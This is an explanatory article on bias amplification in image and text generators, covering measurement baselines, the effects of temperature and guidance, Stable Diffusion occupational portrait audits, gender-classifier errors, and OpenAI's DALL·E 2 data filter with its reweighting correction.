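# Bias amplification in generative AI: how training data, data filters and prompts favor dominant groups and views

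## What bias amplification is and how it is measured

Bias amplification occurs when a machine-learning model's outputs are more lopsided than some baseline, such as the data the model learned from or the population it depicts. For example, women hold about 48% of science jobs in the United States. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, used five gender-neutral prompts to ask four versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, for pictures of a scientist. Women appeared in 1% to 18% of the pictures, depending on the version.

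The 48% figure combines fields as different as physics (about 20% women) and psychology (about 75%), and many people who hear "scientist" may think of a physicist. But even compared with physics, all four versions showed too few women, though the best came close. A face-analysis program sorted the pictures into men and women. One of the two researchers checked 50 pictures by eye and agreed with the program on 48 of them.

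Researchers distinguish representational harm from allocative harm. A system causes representational harm when it depicts a group in a stereotyped or demeaning way, or leaves the group out. It causes allocative harm when it distributes opportunities or resources unfairly, as when a résumé screener passes over qualified applicants from one group. The scientist pictures are a case of representational harm. They don't directly deprive anyone of a job, so evidence about portraits cannot replace evidence about hiring.

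The scientist figures also don't show the cause. The photographs that Stable Diffusion learned from may have contained hardly any women scientists, in which case the model reproduced what was there. Or they may have contained a fair number, and something later in the process made them rarer in the output. Only the second is amplification of the data, and telling the two apart requires examining how a model gets from web pages to an output.

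### From web page to output

Developers begin by collecting text or captioned images, mostly from the web. A common source is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that is much larger than more curated sources. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026), an audit of six widely used text collections, lists about 4.3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for Wikipedia and 156 billion for C4, a cleaned-up extract of Common Crawl. Groups that write little online, or that others write about in one narrow way, are therefore underrepresented or narrowly portrayed in the data from the start.

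After collection, data filters, which are automatic rules or classifiers, decide which items enter the training data. Developers use them to remove junk or unsafe material, but a filter's pass rate, the share of items about a given group that it keeps, can differ between groups. For example, suppose 70% of the collected pictures of a profession show men and 30% show women. If a filter keeps half of the men's pictures and 40% of the women's, men's share rises to about 74% before any model is trained.

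In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of a text or to reconstruct an image to which the developers have added noise. Because this training rewards matching the data rather than exaggerating it, *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) treats amplification as a puzzle to explain.

Many models then go through preference training, which makes them more likely to produce outputs that people, or a model of people's judgments, rate higher. If raters prefer familiar answers, this training can narrow the range of outputs.

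The last influence is the user's prompt. "A photo of an engineer" is underspecified because it leaves gender, age and race open, so the model has to fill them in. Wording matters, but its effect is easy to overstate. Gupta and Brown compared their five wordings for each job and found that the share of men varied with an average standard deviation of 10 to 13 points. But they used only 20 pictures per wording, and with so few, chance alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 11 points.

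### Who writes the data

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, under the heading "Size Doesn't Guarantee Diversity", Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argued that even a very large web crawl can leave people out. They argued that the range of people represented narrows at several stages as web text becomes a dataset, each time in favor of those who already dominate, and that collecting more text repeats this narrowing on a larger scale.

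Training data first narrows because some groups are less likely to be online. *Global number of Internet users increases, but disparities deepen key digital divides* (2025), a release from ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, reports that 94% of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 23% in low-income countries. Worldwide, 77% of men and 71% of women use it. Writing online is more uneven than reading. Bender and colleagues cite surveys that put women and girls at 8.8% to 15% of Wikipedia's contributors, and a 2016 poll in which 67% of US users of the forum Reddit were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. OpenAI built the training data for its language model GPT-2 from pages that Reddit users had linked to. Harassment narrows participation further. Bender and colleagues describe cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats but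 not the accounts that sent the threats.

Crawlers then collect pages by following links, so a community with few incoming links is hard to find. The paper's example is a circle of older bloggers who wrote at length about age discrimination. A crawler is less likely to reach their blogs than better-connected ones.

Developers then filter the data. For GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, OpenAI trained a classifier to select the Common Crawl pages most similar to GPT-2's Reddit-linked data, Wikipedia and a set of books. Reddit users' tastes therefore influenced which pages were kept from a far larger crawl. The C4 dataset excludes every page that contains any of about 400 listed words, most of them sexual. This removes pornography and some hate speech, but also pages where gay and transgender people use the same words about themselves.

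Language shows the pattern in numbers. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) sets each language's share of Common Crawl pages beside its share of the world's speakers:

| Language | Share of pages | Share of speakers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% |
| German | 5.7% | 1.6% |
| Japanese | 5.6% | 1.5% |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 6.8% |
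| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% |

English is far ahead in absolute terms, but German and Japanese are even more over-represented for their number of speakers. Developers' choices seem to tilt the balance further toward English. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimates that English makes up a much larger share of models' pretraining data than of Common Crawl. The researchers estimated this indirectly, by having each model generate 100,000 pieces of text and assuming that the mix of languages matched its training data. If models produce a larger share of English than they were trained on, the estimate is too high. The researchers checked their method against the published language mix of Llama 2, a model from Meta, but they used a rank correlation, which tests the order of the languages and not the size of their shares.

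For small languages, the subject matter of the text is also a problem. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a web dataset covering 1,868 combinations of language and script. In 70% of these combinations, more than half the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites, mostly Bible sites.

Training data also reflects when it was written. Most documents in the English part of C4 date from after 2011, and the collection draws heavily on Wikipedia, patents and US news, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). Even recent text can become outdated. Bender and colleagues use the term "value-lock" for the risk that a model trained on a fixed snapshot will keep repeating older, less inclusive language after society has changed. Their example is the Black Lives Matter movement. As it grew, Wikipedia's editors covered new shootings of Black people faster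 and more fully, and also wrote and revised articles on older ones, so a model trained on an earlier copy of Wikipedia would learn the earlier framing.

The argument's participation figures are hard to dispute, though some are old and American. Its claims about which views the text contains are mostly inferred from who writes it, and the paper acknowledges that nobody had measured what else GPT-3's filter removed. A larger crawl does contain more writing by small groups in absolute terms, and a prompt that asks for their writing can draw on it. But size alone doesn't change the proportions, which are what count when a prompt doesn't specify whose views to include.

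### Three baselines

Researchers use the word "amplification" for bias relative to three different baselines: the training data, the real population and an equal split. The choice of baseline can greatly change the measured amplification, as it does for images of engineers. Seshadri and colleagues found women in 25% of the images in Stable Diffusion's training data whose captions mention an engineer. Women made up 10% of the engineers that the model generated. Gupta and Brown, using US labor statistics, put women at 16% of engineers.

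| Baseline | Women among engineers | Is an output with 10% women more skewed? |
|---|---|---|
| Training images, all captions mentioning an engineer | 25% | Yes, by 15 points |
| Training images, captions that name no gender | 10% | No |
| US workforce | 16% | Yes, by 6 points |
| Equal split | 50% | Yes, by 40 points |

The same pictures count as amplified on three rows and as faithful on one. The baseline on that one row is a subset of the training data, so a complete description of a baseline must specify which part of the training data it covers. Similarly, in the filter example above, an output with 74% men amplifies the skew of the crawl but only reproduces the skew of the filtered data.

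*Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) defines bias against an ideal reference and treats the shift from training data to outputs separately. The gap between outputs and reference is the gap between data and reference plus the shift from data to outputs. In the engineer example, with the US workforce as the reference and all captions as the data, the share of engineers who are women is 9 points higher in the data than in the workforce. The share in the outputs is 15 points lower than in the data, which leaves it 6 points below the workforce. Comparing only the outputs with the workforce would show this 6-point gap but miss the two larger gaps that partly cancel.

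Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) argue in *How I Met Your Bias* that studies comparing a model's outputs with real-world statistics cannot show whether the model amplified the bias in its training data or copied it. The difference determines the remedy, which is better data if the model copied the bias, or a change in training or in how outputs are sampled if the model amplified it.

A population baseline tests whether generated images resemble the world, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) compared image generators with labor data for 75 professions. In stereotypically male jobs, the share of men in the images was about 12 percentage points higher than in US data but only 8.5 points higher than in global data, so the result depends on which population is used. In stereotypically female jobs, the study found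 no statistically significant difference from the labor data. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) compared two generators with Finnish statistics. In occupations where women hold 40% to 60% of the jobs, OpenAI's DALL·E 3 drew women 3% of the time, while Ideogram drew them 48% of the time. Ideogram stayed within the real range in all five groups of occupations, which shows that image generators do not necessarily exaggerate.

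Yet Ideogram's pictures would fail the equal-split test. In jobs where under 10% of Finnish workers are women, it drew women about 8% of the time, which is accurate but 42 points below parity. Whether that is a fault depends on what the pictures are for. A reader of a statistical report may want accuracy, while a publisher of children's books may not want every firefighter to be a man. Counts of workers or images can't determine whether to aim for an equal split, because that is a choice about how things should look.

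### The measure

The usual measure goes back to *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), which studied systems that label photographs rather than generate them. One task was to name the activity in a picture and the person doing it. Women were the cooks in 66% of the training pictures of cooking, but on new pictures from the same source, the trained system labeled the cook a woman 84% of the time. Across 212 activities, the lean toward the majority gender grew by an average of 5 percentage points. Fewer than half of the activities showed amplification, and it was stronger where the training data were already lopsided. For example, men made up 88% of the people shown "tuning" (an instrument or an engine, for instance) in the training data, and 100% in the system's labels.

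Seshadri and colleagues adapted the idea to image generators. For a given group, let T be its percentage in the training data and G its percentage in the outputs. Then

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

The vertical bars mean that only the distance from an even split counts, not its direction. If men make up 70% of the data and 90% of the outputs, A is 40 − 20 = 20 points. For the cooking pictures, A is 34 − 16 = 18 points. A is zero when the outputs are as skewed as the data, and negative when they are less skewed.

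The formula is misleading when the majority switches from one gender to the other. About 92% of US hair stylists are women, but women made up only 31% of the hair stylists in images from SDXL, one of the Stable Diffusion versions that Gupta and Brown tested. With the workforce figure in place of T, A is 19 − 42 = −23, which indicates a smaller skew even though the majority switched from women to men. Seshadri and colleagues avoid this problem by excluding occupations where the majority switches. Gupta and Brown instead subtract the workforce percentage from the image percentage, which gives −61 points for hair stylists. However, this method counts any drop in the share of women in a female-dominated job as worse bias, even when the drop brings the images closer to balance.

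### How a perfect copy can still amplify

Suppose a language model has learned its data perfectly. If 70% of the texts continue with a man and 30% with a woman, the model assigns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Before drawing an output, the software adjusts these probabilities using a setting called temperature. It raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

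At temperature 1, the 70/30 split doesn't change, so A is 0. At temperature 0.5, the power is 2, so 0.7 becomes 0.49 and 0.3 becomes 0.09. Rescaling these to add up to 100% gives a split of about 84 to 16, and A is 14. Always choosing the most likely answer gives 100 to 0, and A is 30. Temperatures above 1 narrow the gap, so at temperature 2 the split is about 60 to 40. Smaller minorities lose a larger fraction of their share when the temperature is below 1. At temperature 0.5, a 95/5 split becomes 99.7 to 0.3. A 50/50 split stays the same at any temperature.

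This arithmetic assumes that a single draw determines the trait directly. If the model instead draws a name that implies the trait, the result can reverse. Suppose the 70% for men is spread evenly over seventy names at 1% each, while the 30% for women is all on one name. Squaring the probabilities gives each man's name 0.0001, or 0.007 in total, and the woman's name 0.09, so men drop to about 7% of the outputs. Low temperature favors whichever group's probability is most concentrated, which is often, but not always, the majority group.

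Similar logic applies to systems that label pictures. If 70% of the people pictured are men and a photograph gives no clue to the person's gender, always guessing "man" is right 70% of the time, whereas guessing men and women in a 70/30 ratio is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Zhao and colleagues point out that, in the simplest case, a classifier trained only for accuracy learns to always choose the majority label.

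Image generators like Stable Diffusion have a comparable control, called guidance. These models start from noise and remove it in steps. At each step the software computes one prediction with the prompt and one without, and pushes the image further along the difference. Roos and colleagues trained models on datasets whose skew they had set, then changed only the sampling settings. The outputs could be less skewed than the data when guidance was weak, but were more skewed when it was strong. In Stable Diffusion, changing only the number of steps raised the share of lawyers shown as men, the stereotype, from 94.9% to 98.7%. Roos and colleagues did not estimate the share in that model's training data, so this result shows that the skew depends on the settings, but not that it exceeds the skew in the data. They suggest using a very large number of steps to reveal what a model has "really" learned.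 But people use these models at ordinary settings, and an audit is hard to interpret if it does not report which settings it used.

### Faces, views and variety

Besides favoring some groups, a model can favor some views, for example by answering political questions the way one party's voters would. The baseline is harder to choose for views than for groups, because there is no particular reason to treat an equal split among opinions as correct, and a survey records only one population's opinions at one time.

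*Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows a skew in views growing from balanced data. The researchers trained GPT-2 further on 1,518 US news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. A classifier rated 47% of the model's articles right-leaning before this training and 54% after it. When they retrained the model repeatedly on its own articles, the figure peaked at 68%. They call this growth over rounds "amplification", which uses yet another baseline, the model's own earlier output. They also had the model always choose the most likely continuation, which may have contributed to the drift, given the arithmetic above.

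Loss of variety is separate from both kinds of skew. A story generator that alternates between one stock man and one stock woman is balanced by gender but has little variety, while a set of portraits with 90% men can vary in every other respect. In practice, the problems tend to occur together. When one answer is already the most common, a process that removes rare outputs usually increases that answer's share, which increases skew. When no answer is more common than the others, variety can shrink without reducing any group's share.

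The ten cases below range from occupational portraits to AI-assisted writing and models trained on other models' output. Each uses measurements with a baseline that readers can check, and together they cover the process from data filtering to use. Several are included because closer analysis reduced or reversed the original finding.

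## Portraits by occupation: Stable Diffusion compared with its training images

Researchers who study occupational portraits often choose Stable Diffusion because the model and its training data are public. The data come from LAION, a collection of captioned images from the web. The first large audits still compared the portraits with labor statistics, and the comparison with LAION came later.

### The first audits

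For *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues generated 100 images for each of ten jobs by giving Stable Diffusion 1.4 the prompt "A photo of the face of" followed by the job title. They sorted the faces by gender and race using CLIP, a model that compares images with text or with other images. For each category, they averaged CLIP's numerical descriptions of photographs of people who had stated their own gender and race, then assigned each generated face to the category with the nearest average. This method classified every nurse, housekeeper and flight attendant as a woman, although women were only a slight majority of US flight attendants. It classified 99% of the software developers as white, compared with 56% of those in the US workforce.

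The images did not always exaggerate the labor statistics. In the US, a larger share of cooks than of chefs are white, yet most of the generated cooks were non-white and most of the generated chefs were white. Chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks, and Bianchi and colleagues conclude that the model associates whiteness with prestige. They also cite pilots and software developers, but ten jobs are few for such a claim. They chose some of the ten because the real workforce was already lopsided and they wanted to draw attention to striking examples, so their figures don't show how the model portrays people in a typical job.

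In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) studied portraits for 146 jobs from three systems: Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and OpenAI's DALL·E 2. To avoid assigning a gender to people who don't exist, they compared the portraits with 2,040 reference pictures, generated from prompts that combined four gender terms with 17 ethnicity terms. Software sorted the reference pictures into 24 groups by visual similarity, and the researchers checked which group each portrait resembled most. About 40% of the portraits matched a single group, made up mostly of pictures whose prompts asked for a white man or a white person of unstated gender.

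The next table divides the jobs into fifths by the share of US workers in each job who are women. The last three columns give the share of portraits that fell into groups associated with the word "woman".

| Jobs, by share of women | US workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Second fifth | 26.5% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
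| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4% | 54.3% | 46.3% | 21.6% |
| Highest fifth | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

Women's share is lower than in the workforce in almost every cell. If the models exaggerated every stereotype, it would be lower in the top rows but higher in the bottom rows. In the fourth row, women's share is 14 points lower in Stable Diffusion 1.4's portraits than in the workforce, but the amplification formula gives a negative value because the portraits are closer to an even split. Black people are also underrepresented. In the fifth of jobs with the most Black workers, 22% of the US workforce is Black, but only 17% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's portraits and 4.5% of DALL·E 2's fell into groups associated with Black people.

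### Comparing portraits with LAION

Neither audit could show whether the model had copied the imbalances in its training data or exaggerated them. *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) compared portraits generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 1.8 million LAION images covering about 150 occupations. In 56% of the occupations, the generated portraits were further from an even gender split than the LAION images. In 22% they were closer, and in the remaining 22% the difference was within 4 points. Teachers, for example, were close to evenly split by gender in LAION but not in the generated portraits.

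Friedrich and colleagues used CLIP to select the LAION images that best matched each job's prompt, and they acknowledge that CLIP's own stereotypes may have affected the selection. For example, if CLIP matches "firefighter" more readily with pictures of men, the selected images will include a smaller share of women than LAION's firefighter images do, and the comparison will understate how much Stable Diffusion amplifies the bias.

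Seshadri and colleagues instead searched LAION's captions and, for each of 62 occupations, randomly selected 500 images whose captions mentioned the job. They then generated 500 images per occupation with each of four prompts, which asked for a photo of the worker's face, a portrait photo, a photo of the worker smiling, or a photo of the worker at work, for a total of 124,000 images per model version. They used CLIP to classify gender in both sets and kept only images with a single face and a CLIP confidence of at least 90%. Seven people also judged 200 of the images, and CLIP agreed with their majority 98% of the time.

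On average, the generated images were 12.57 points further from an even gender split than the training images. This figure is affected by a difference in wording, because the prompts never mention gender, whereas about 60% of the training captions do, through a word like "female", a pronoun or a first name.

Caption writers seem to mention gender more often when it is unexpected. In pictures of mechanics, captions gave the person's gender for 68% of the women and 30% of the men. Leaving out pictures with gendered captions therefore removes a larger share of the women than of the men. Women make up 17.6% of the mechanics in the training images, so 1,000 pictures would show 176 women and 824 men. Without the gendered captions, about 56 women and 577 men remain, and women's share falls to about 9%.

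This matters because an image generator learns which pictures go with which captions. A picture captioned "female mechanic" mainly affects what it draws for "female mechanic", and has less effect on what it draws for "mechanic" alone. A model that had learned its data perfectly would still draw about 9% women when asked for a mechanic, and comparing that share with all the training pictures would make it look like amplification. The same effect explains the result for engineers, because pictures whose captions gave a gender showed 40% women, which raised the overall share from 10% to 25%.

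Captions and prompts differ in more than their gender words. LAION captions with the word "president" refer to the heads of companies, charities and sports teams, while the prompt "a photo of the face of a president" produces something like a US head of state. So for each job, the researchers also selected the 500 captions worded most like the prompts. The table gives the average amplification, in points, relative to each set of training captions.

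| Training captions used as the baseline | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All that mention the job | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Those that state no gender | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Those most similar to the prompts | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Most similar, and no gender stated | 4.35 | 3.59 |

For the last test, Seshadri and colleagues changed the prompts instead of the baseline, using the training captions as prompts with ten images for each. Average amplification fell to 0.68 points, or 2.05 points for captions without gender words. Both are small but statistically distinguishable from zero.

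### What remains after the correction

About two thirds of the apparent amplification disappears when the baseline is limited to training images whose captions resemble the prompts. So the model mostly reproduces the link between captions and pictures that it learned. But a user who types "engineer" still rarely gets a picture of a woman without asking for one, even though the web images used for training include a fair number of women engineers. Adding more pictures captioned "female engineer" would probably do little to fix this. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to read more like the prompts people use.

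The engineer example is also simpler than the full results. In the paper's detailed tables, women are 20.6% of the engineers in the training images. In Stable Diffusion 1.4's output, they are between 0% and 2.6%, depending on the prompt. In version 1.5's output, they are 10.6% with the "face" prompt but below 2% with the other three. If women really are 10% of the engineers in training images whose captions don't indicate gender, most of the prompts still amplified the skew for engineers.

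The remaining amplification depends heavily on the prompt's wording. With both corrections, Stable Diffusion 1.4 shows amplification of 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of", which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a statistically significant 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of". For example, women were 29% of the attorneys in the training data, but 43% in the "face" images, 9% in the "portrait" images and 65% in the "at work" images. The word "portrait" may be associated with older, more formal pictures of men, but the study didn't test this.

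The averages exclude occupations where the majority switched, so they leave out some of the largest changes. Five occupations, including "supervisor", switched with every prompt in both model versions. Women were 65% of the supervisors in the training images but 5% to 18% in Stable Diffusion 1.4's output. Differences between captions and prompts might explain this too, but the researchers say they can't yet account for it.

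Another possible source is the part of CLIP that Stable Diffusion uses to turn a prompt into numbers. OpenAI trained CLIP on data it has not published, so CLIP may add associations that LAION doesn't contain. Researchers can't separate the two sources by examining LAION alone.

### What the sampler adds

Guidance, the control that pushes an image further toward the prompt, can add skew after training. At each step the software computes

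guided prediction = prediction with prompt + w × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

where w sets the strength. Each prediction tells the software which small change would make the image more probable. Adding the difference w times therefore roughly multiplies an image's probability by a factor, which is

(probability given the prompt ÷ probability without the prompt)^w

Suppose 70% of the pictures that match a prompt show men, and half of all pictures of people do. With w = 1, men get a weight of 0.7 × (0.7 ÷ 0.5) = 0.98 and women get 0.3 × (0.3 ÷ 0.5) = 0.18. After rescaling, men make up 84%, the same share as when sampling at temperature 0.5. But if 70% of all pictures of people show men, both ratios equal 1 and the split stays at 70/30. So guidance should exaggerate traits that the prompt makes more common than usual, rather than whatever is common overall.

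This calculation treats all pictures of one gender alike, and real samplers follow the formula only approximately. At a common default setting (w = 6.5), the calculation would predict over 99% men, but the attorney images show that actual outputs can be far more mixed. The formula predicts the direction of the effect better than its size.

In their December 2025 experiments, Roos and colleagues also compared deterministic samplers with random ones. In a deterministic sampler, the initial noise and the settings fully determine the image. A random sampler adds a little fresh noise as it generates the image. The researchers used a model trained on pictures of handwritten digits, where each digit had its own background color in 90% of cases. More fresh noise made the usual color more frequent, although they had expected it to produce more rare images and so reduce the skew.

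They suggest that most paths from noise to image lead to the common type, so a random jump to another path usually lands on one of these. Consistent with this account, noise added very early or very late had almost no effect, presumably because the model sets the background color in between.

The effect of the number of steps is harder to explain. With the digits, it mattered only when the sampler added fresh noise. But in Stable Diffusion, more steps increased the share of male lawyers even with a deterministic sampler, so random jumps can't be the cause. The researchers also suggest that taking few steps introduces numerical errors, which push some images toward rarer types. If so, these errors account for part of the lower skew at few steps. Taking fewer steps could still be useful, because a score that predicts which images people prefer stopped improving before the skew leveled off.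 The gain would be modest, since even the lowest setting gave about 95% men.

Guidance can also be used to reduce skew. Friedrich and colleagues' method, Fair Diffusion, adds a second push to the one from the prompt. For each image, the software randomly pushes either toward "female person" and away from "male person" or the reverse, with equal probability. The rest of the picture stays largely the same. The researchers divided the occupations into those with more men and those with more women, and the median of each group moved to within 4 points of an even split. Users who prefer to match the workforce's proportions can change the probabilities, for example to 70/30.

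The method requires no retraining, but someone has to decide in advance which traits to adjust and for which prompts. The method also depends on what the model has learned to draw. Instructions that involved non-binary people gave unstable results, and images for "dishwasher" were hard to edit because the model often drew the appliance.

### Four generations and one gender classifier

In a September 2026 paper, Gupta and Brown compared Stable Diffusion's images with US labor statistics to see whether the skew shrank in later versions. They generated 8,000 images of 20 occupations with versions 1.5, 2.1, SDXL and 3 Medium. Men appeared in 76.4% of the images. According to the abstract, the models underrepresent women by 20 to 46 percentage points on average, but the two ends of that range cover different sets of jobs. Across all 20 jobs, the average shortfall runs from 20.4 points in version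 3 Medium to 31.2 in SDXL. The 46-point figure is SDXL's average for the ten jobs that women have historically dominated.

Those ten jobs produced the most surprising result, which is that 57.6% of their images showed men. Luccioni and colleagues' figures show a similar shortage of women for DALL·E 2. In the two fifths of jobs where most workers are women, only about 39% of its portraits fell into groups associated with "woman". But for both versions of Stable Diffusion that they tested, the share was over 60%. Seshadri and colleagues tested one of the same models as Gupta and Brown, version 1.5, and their counts are very different:

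| Job | Women in US workforce | Seshadri and colleagues, version 1.5 | Gupta and Brown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 87% | 100% | 65% (version 1.5) |
| Hairdresser or hair stylist | 92% | 95–100% | 30–48% (all four versions) |
| Teacher | 74% | 58–87% | 17–24% (three older versions) |
| Programmer | 22% | 0–1% | 0% (version 1.5) |

The two studies agree on programmers and disagree on jobs where most workers are women. Prompt wording can't explain the disagreement about nurses, because all four of Seshadri and colleagues' prompts produced 100% women, including one that, like some of Gupta and Brown's prompts, placed the nurse at work.

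A more likely cause is DeepFace, the program that Gupta and Brown used to classify gender. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested it on generated faces and found it at least 98.5% accurate for men. For women generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1, it was accurate 68.7% of the time when the prompt described them as happy and 11.3% when it described them as unhappy. Almost all of its errors were therefore women classified as men.

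Other tests also found DeepFace less accurate than the alternatives, by varying margins. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), which used 40,000 generated images, DeepFace identified gender correctly in 81% of cases and a rival program, FairFace, in 99%. FairFace's score suggests that the images were clear enough to classify. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) used 1,832 faces from newer generators and found 93% accuracy for DeepFace and over 99% for both FairFace and CLIP. *Text-to-Image Representativity Fairness Evaluation Framework* (2024) identified DeepFace as the main reason its automatic labels differed from human ones.

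Such errors carry over into the measured shares. *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2023) examined the problem for classifiers with average accuracies of 84% to 98.7%. If t is the true share of women, F the classifier's accuracy on women and M its accuracy on men, then

measured share of women = F × t + (1 − M) × (1 − t)

If every nurse pictured is a woman and DeepFace labels 65% of women correctly, the measured share of women is 65%, exactly what Gupta and Brown report for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The same accuracy doesn't explain the results for teachers. If DeepFace also labels 98.5% of men correctly, a measured share of 17% to 24% women implies a true share of about 24% to 35%, still far below Seshadri and colleagues' count. Either DeepFace was even less accurate on the teachers, or the two sets of images really differed.

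Gupta and Brown argue that only an implausibly large error, always in the same direction, could explain their main findings. Their own check gives this some support, since they found two errors in the 50 pictures they reviewed, and an accuracy of 65% on women should have produced six or seven. But the sample is small, so the true error rate could be as high as 14%, and one person did all the labeling. They also turned off the setting that makes DeepFace reject an image in which it finds no face. The program then assigns a gender anyway, so their statement that all images contained detectable faces is hard to rely on.

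The male majorities in female-dominated jobs therefore need to be confirmed with a better classifier. The shortage of women in male-dominated jobs is better supported, since it appears with both CLIP and DeepFace. For balanced occupations, the strength of the evidence is in between. Luccioni and colleagues, who used no gender classifier, also found too few women in these occupations, but the size of the gap is uncertain. For scientists, Gupta and Brown found at most 18% women in any version, whereas Seshadri and colleagues counted 16% to 45% in version 1.5, depending on the prompt.

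The comparison between versions has the same weakness, because DeepFace may be more accurate on faces from some versions than from others. Gupta and Brown ran every version at 512 by 512 pixels to fit a consumer graphics card, although SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium work best at 1024 by 1024. Poorer faces from those two versions could increase DeepFace's errors.

Taken at face value, the figures show no steady trend. The share of men was 77% in versions 1.5 and 2.1, 81% in SDXL and 70% in 3 Medium. Although 3 Medium, the newest of the four, is the best by that measure, its average distance from an even split was 29.1 points, no better than the 28.9 points for version 1.5, the oldest. Version 3 Medium drew more women as teachers and social workers, but it drew 98% of pilots as men, compared with 80% to 88% in the earlier versions. It dates from 2024, and the study did not include Stable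 Diffusion 3.5 or anything later.

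## Data filters: DALL·E 2's safety filter and the CLIP quality filter

The LAION images that served as the baseline for Stable Diffusion were what remained after LAION's developers used CLIP to discard most of the captioned images they had collected. Any skew from this step is part of the training data, so comparing LAION with the generated portraits can't reveal it. Detecting it requires the data from before and after the filter, and few developers release both. OpenAI made such a comparison for the safety filter on DALL·E 2's training data, and outside researchers made one for CLIP as a quality filter.

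### A safety filter that removed more women than men

OpenAI trained DALL·E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. In a 2022 post, it described how it trained classifiers to find violent and sexual images so that it could remove them before training DALL·E 2. For each category, staff wrote a specification and gathered a few hundred images that fitted it and a few hundred that didn't. People then labeled images that the classifier had flagged, which reduced false alarms. Software also searched the dataset for images similar to those the classifier tended to miss, and people labeled these as well.

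OpenAI set the final threshold so that the classifiers would miss very little, even if that meant removing many harmless images. It reasoned that it could always teach a model more later but couldn't easily make it forget what it had learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images did not violate OpenAI's content policy.

To check the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with identical settings, one on the unfiltered data and the other on the filtered data. The filtered version generally produced less graphic and explicit content when asked for it, as intended, but it also drew fewer women. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version drew more men than women, and the filtered version drew almost only men.

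OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. It proposed two causes. The original images may have shown women in sexualized contexts more often than men, in which case even a perfectly accurate filter would remove more women. The classifiers may also have been biased and flagged harmless pictures of women more readily. OpenAI did not measure how much each cause contributed, but since most of the removed images were harmless, the second could account for much of the difference.

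The changes in the caption counts are too small to explain the CEO pictures on their own. Suppose women make up 30% of the CEOs in the original data. If the filter removes 14% of the women and 6% of the men, women's share falls only to about 28%. Strong guidance doesn't explain the rest of the change either. According to the formula in the previous section, guidance exaggerates the difference between pictures that match the prompt and pictures in general, so an equal loss of women from both cancels out. Perhaps the filter removed a much larger fraction of women from pictures of CEOs than from pictures in general. OpenAI did not report how many pictures it generated, so the change may also have been smaller than it looked.

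### Reweighting the images that remain

OpenAI corrected for the filter's effect by giving some of the remaining images more weight during training. It illustrated the idea with a dataset of 50% cats and 50% dogs. If a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs, two thirds of the remaining pictures show cats. Counting each remaining dog picture twice restores the balance.

Real filters affect many kinds of pictures at once, and OpenAI didn't want to list them by hand. Instead, it trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, after drawing equally from both. It then gave each remaining image the weight

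P(unfiltered | image) ÷ P(filtered | image)

where P(unfiltered | image) is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the image came from the unfiltered dataset. An image with a probability of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4.

In the example, dogs make up 1/2 of the unfiltered pictures and 1/3 of the filtered ones. The probability that a dog picture came from the unfiltered set is therefore (1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6, and its weight is 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. The same calculation gives cats a weight of 0.75, so each dog picture counts twice as much as each cat picture.

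OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier simple. A classifier that had learned the filter's exact rule would give every remaining image the same weight, which would correct nothing. A simpler one learns only broad categories, such as pictures of women, and gives more weight to those that the filter reduced.

After further training with these weights, the filtered version of GLIDE behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the prompts where OpenAI had noticed bias. In the weighted captions, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were each within about 1% of their original values. OpenAI gave no new figures for the CEO prompt.

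Reweighting corrects the bias that filtering adds, but not the skew already in the unfiltered data. Even if it worked perfectly, the model would still draw mostly men as CEOs, as the unfiltered version did. It also can't restore a kind of image that a filter removes entirely. If a filter removed every picture of a woman breastfeeding, for example, none would be left to give extra weight to.

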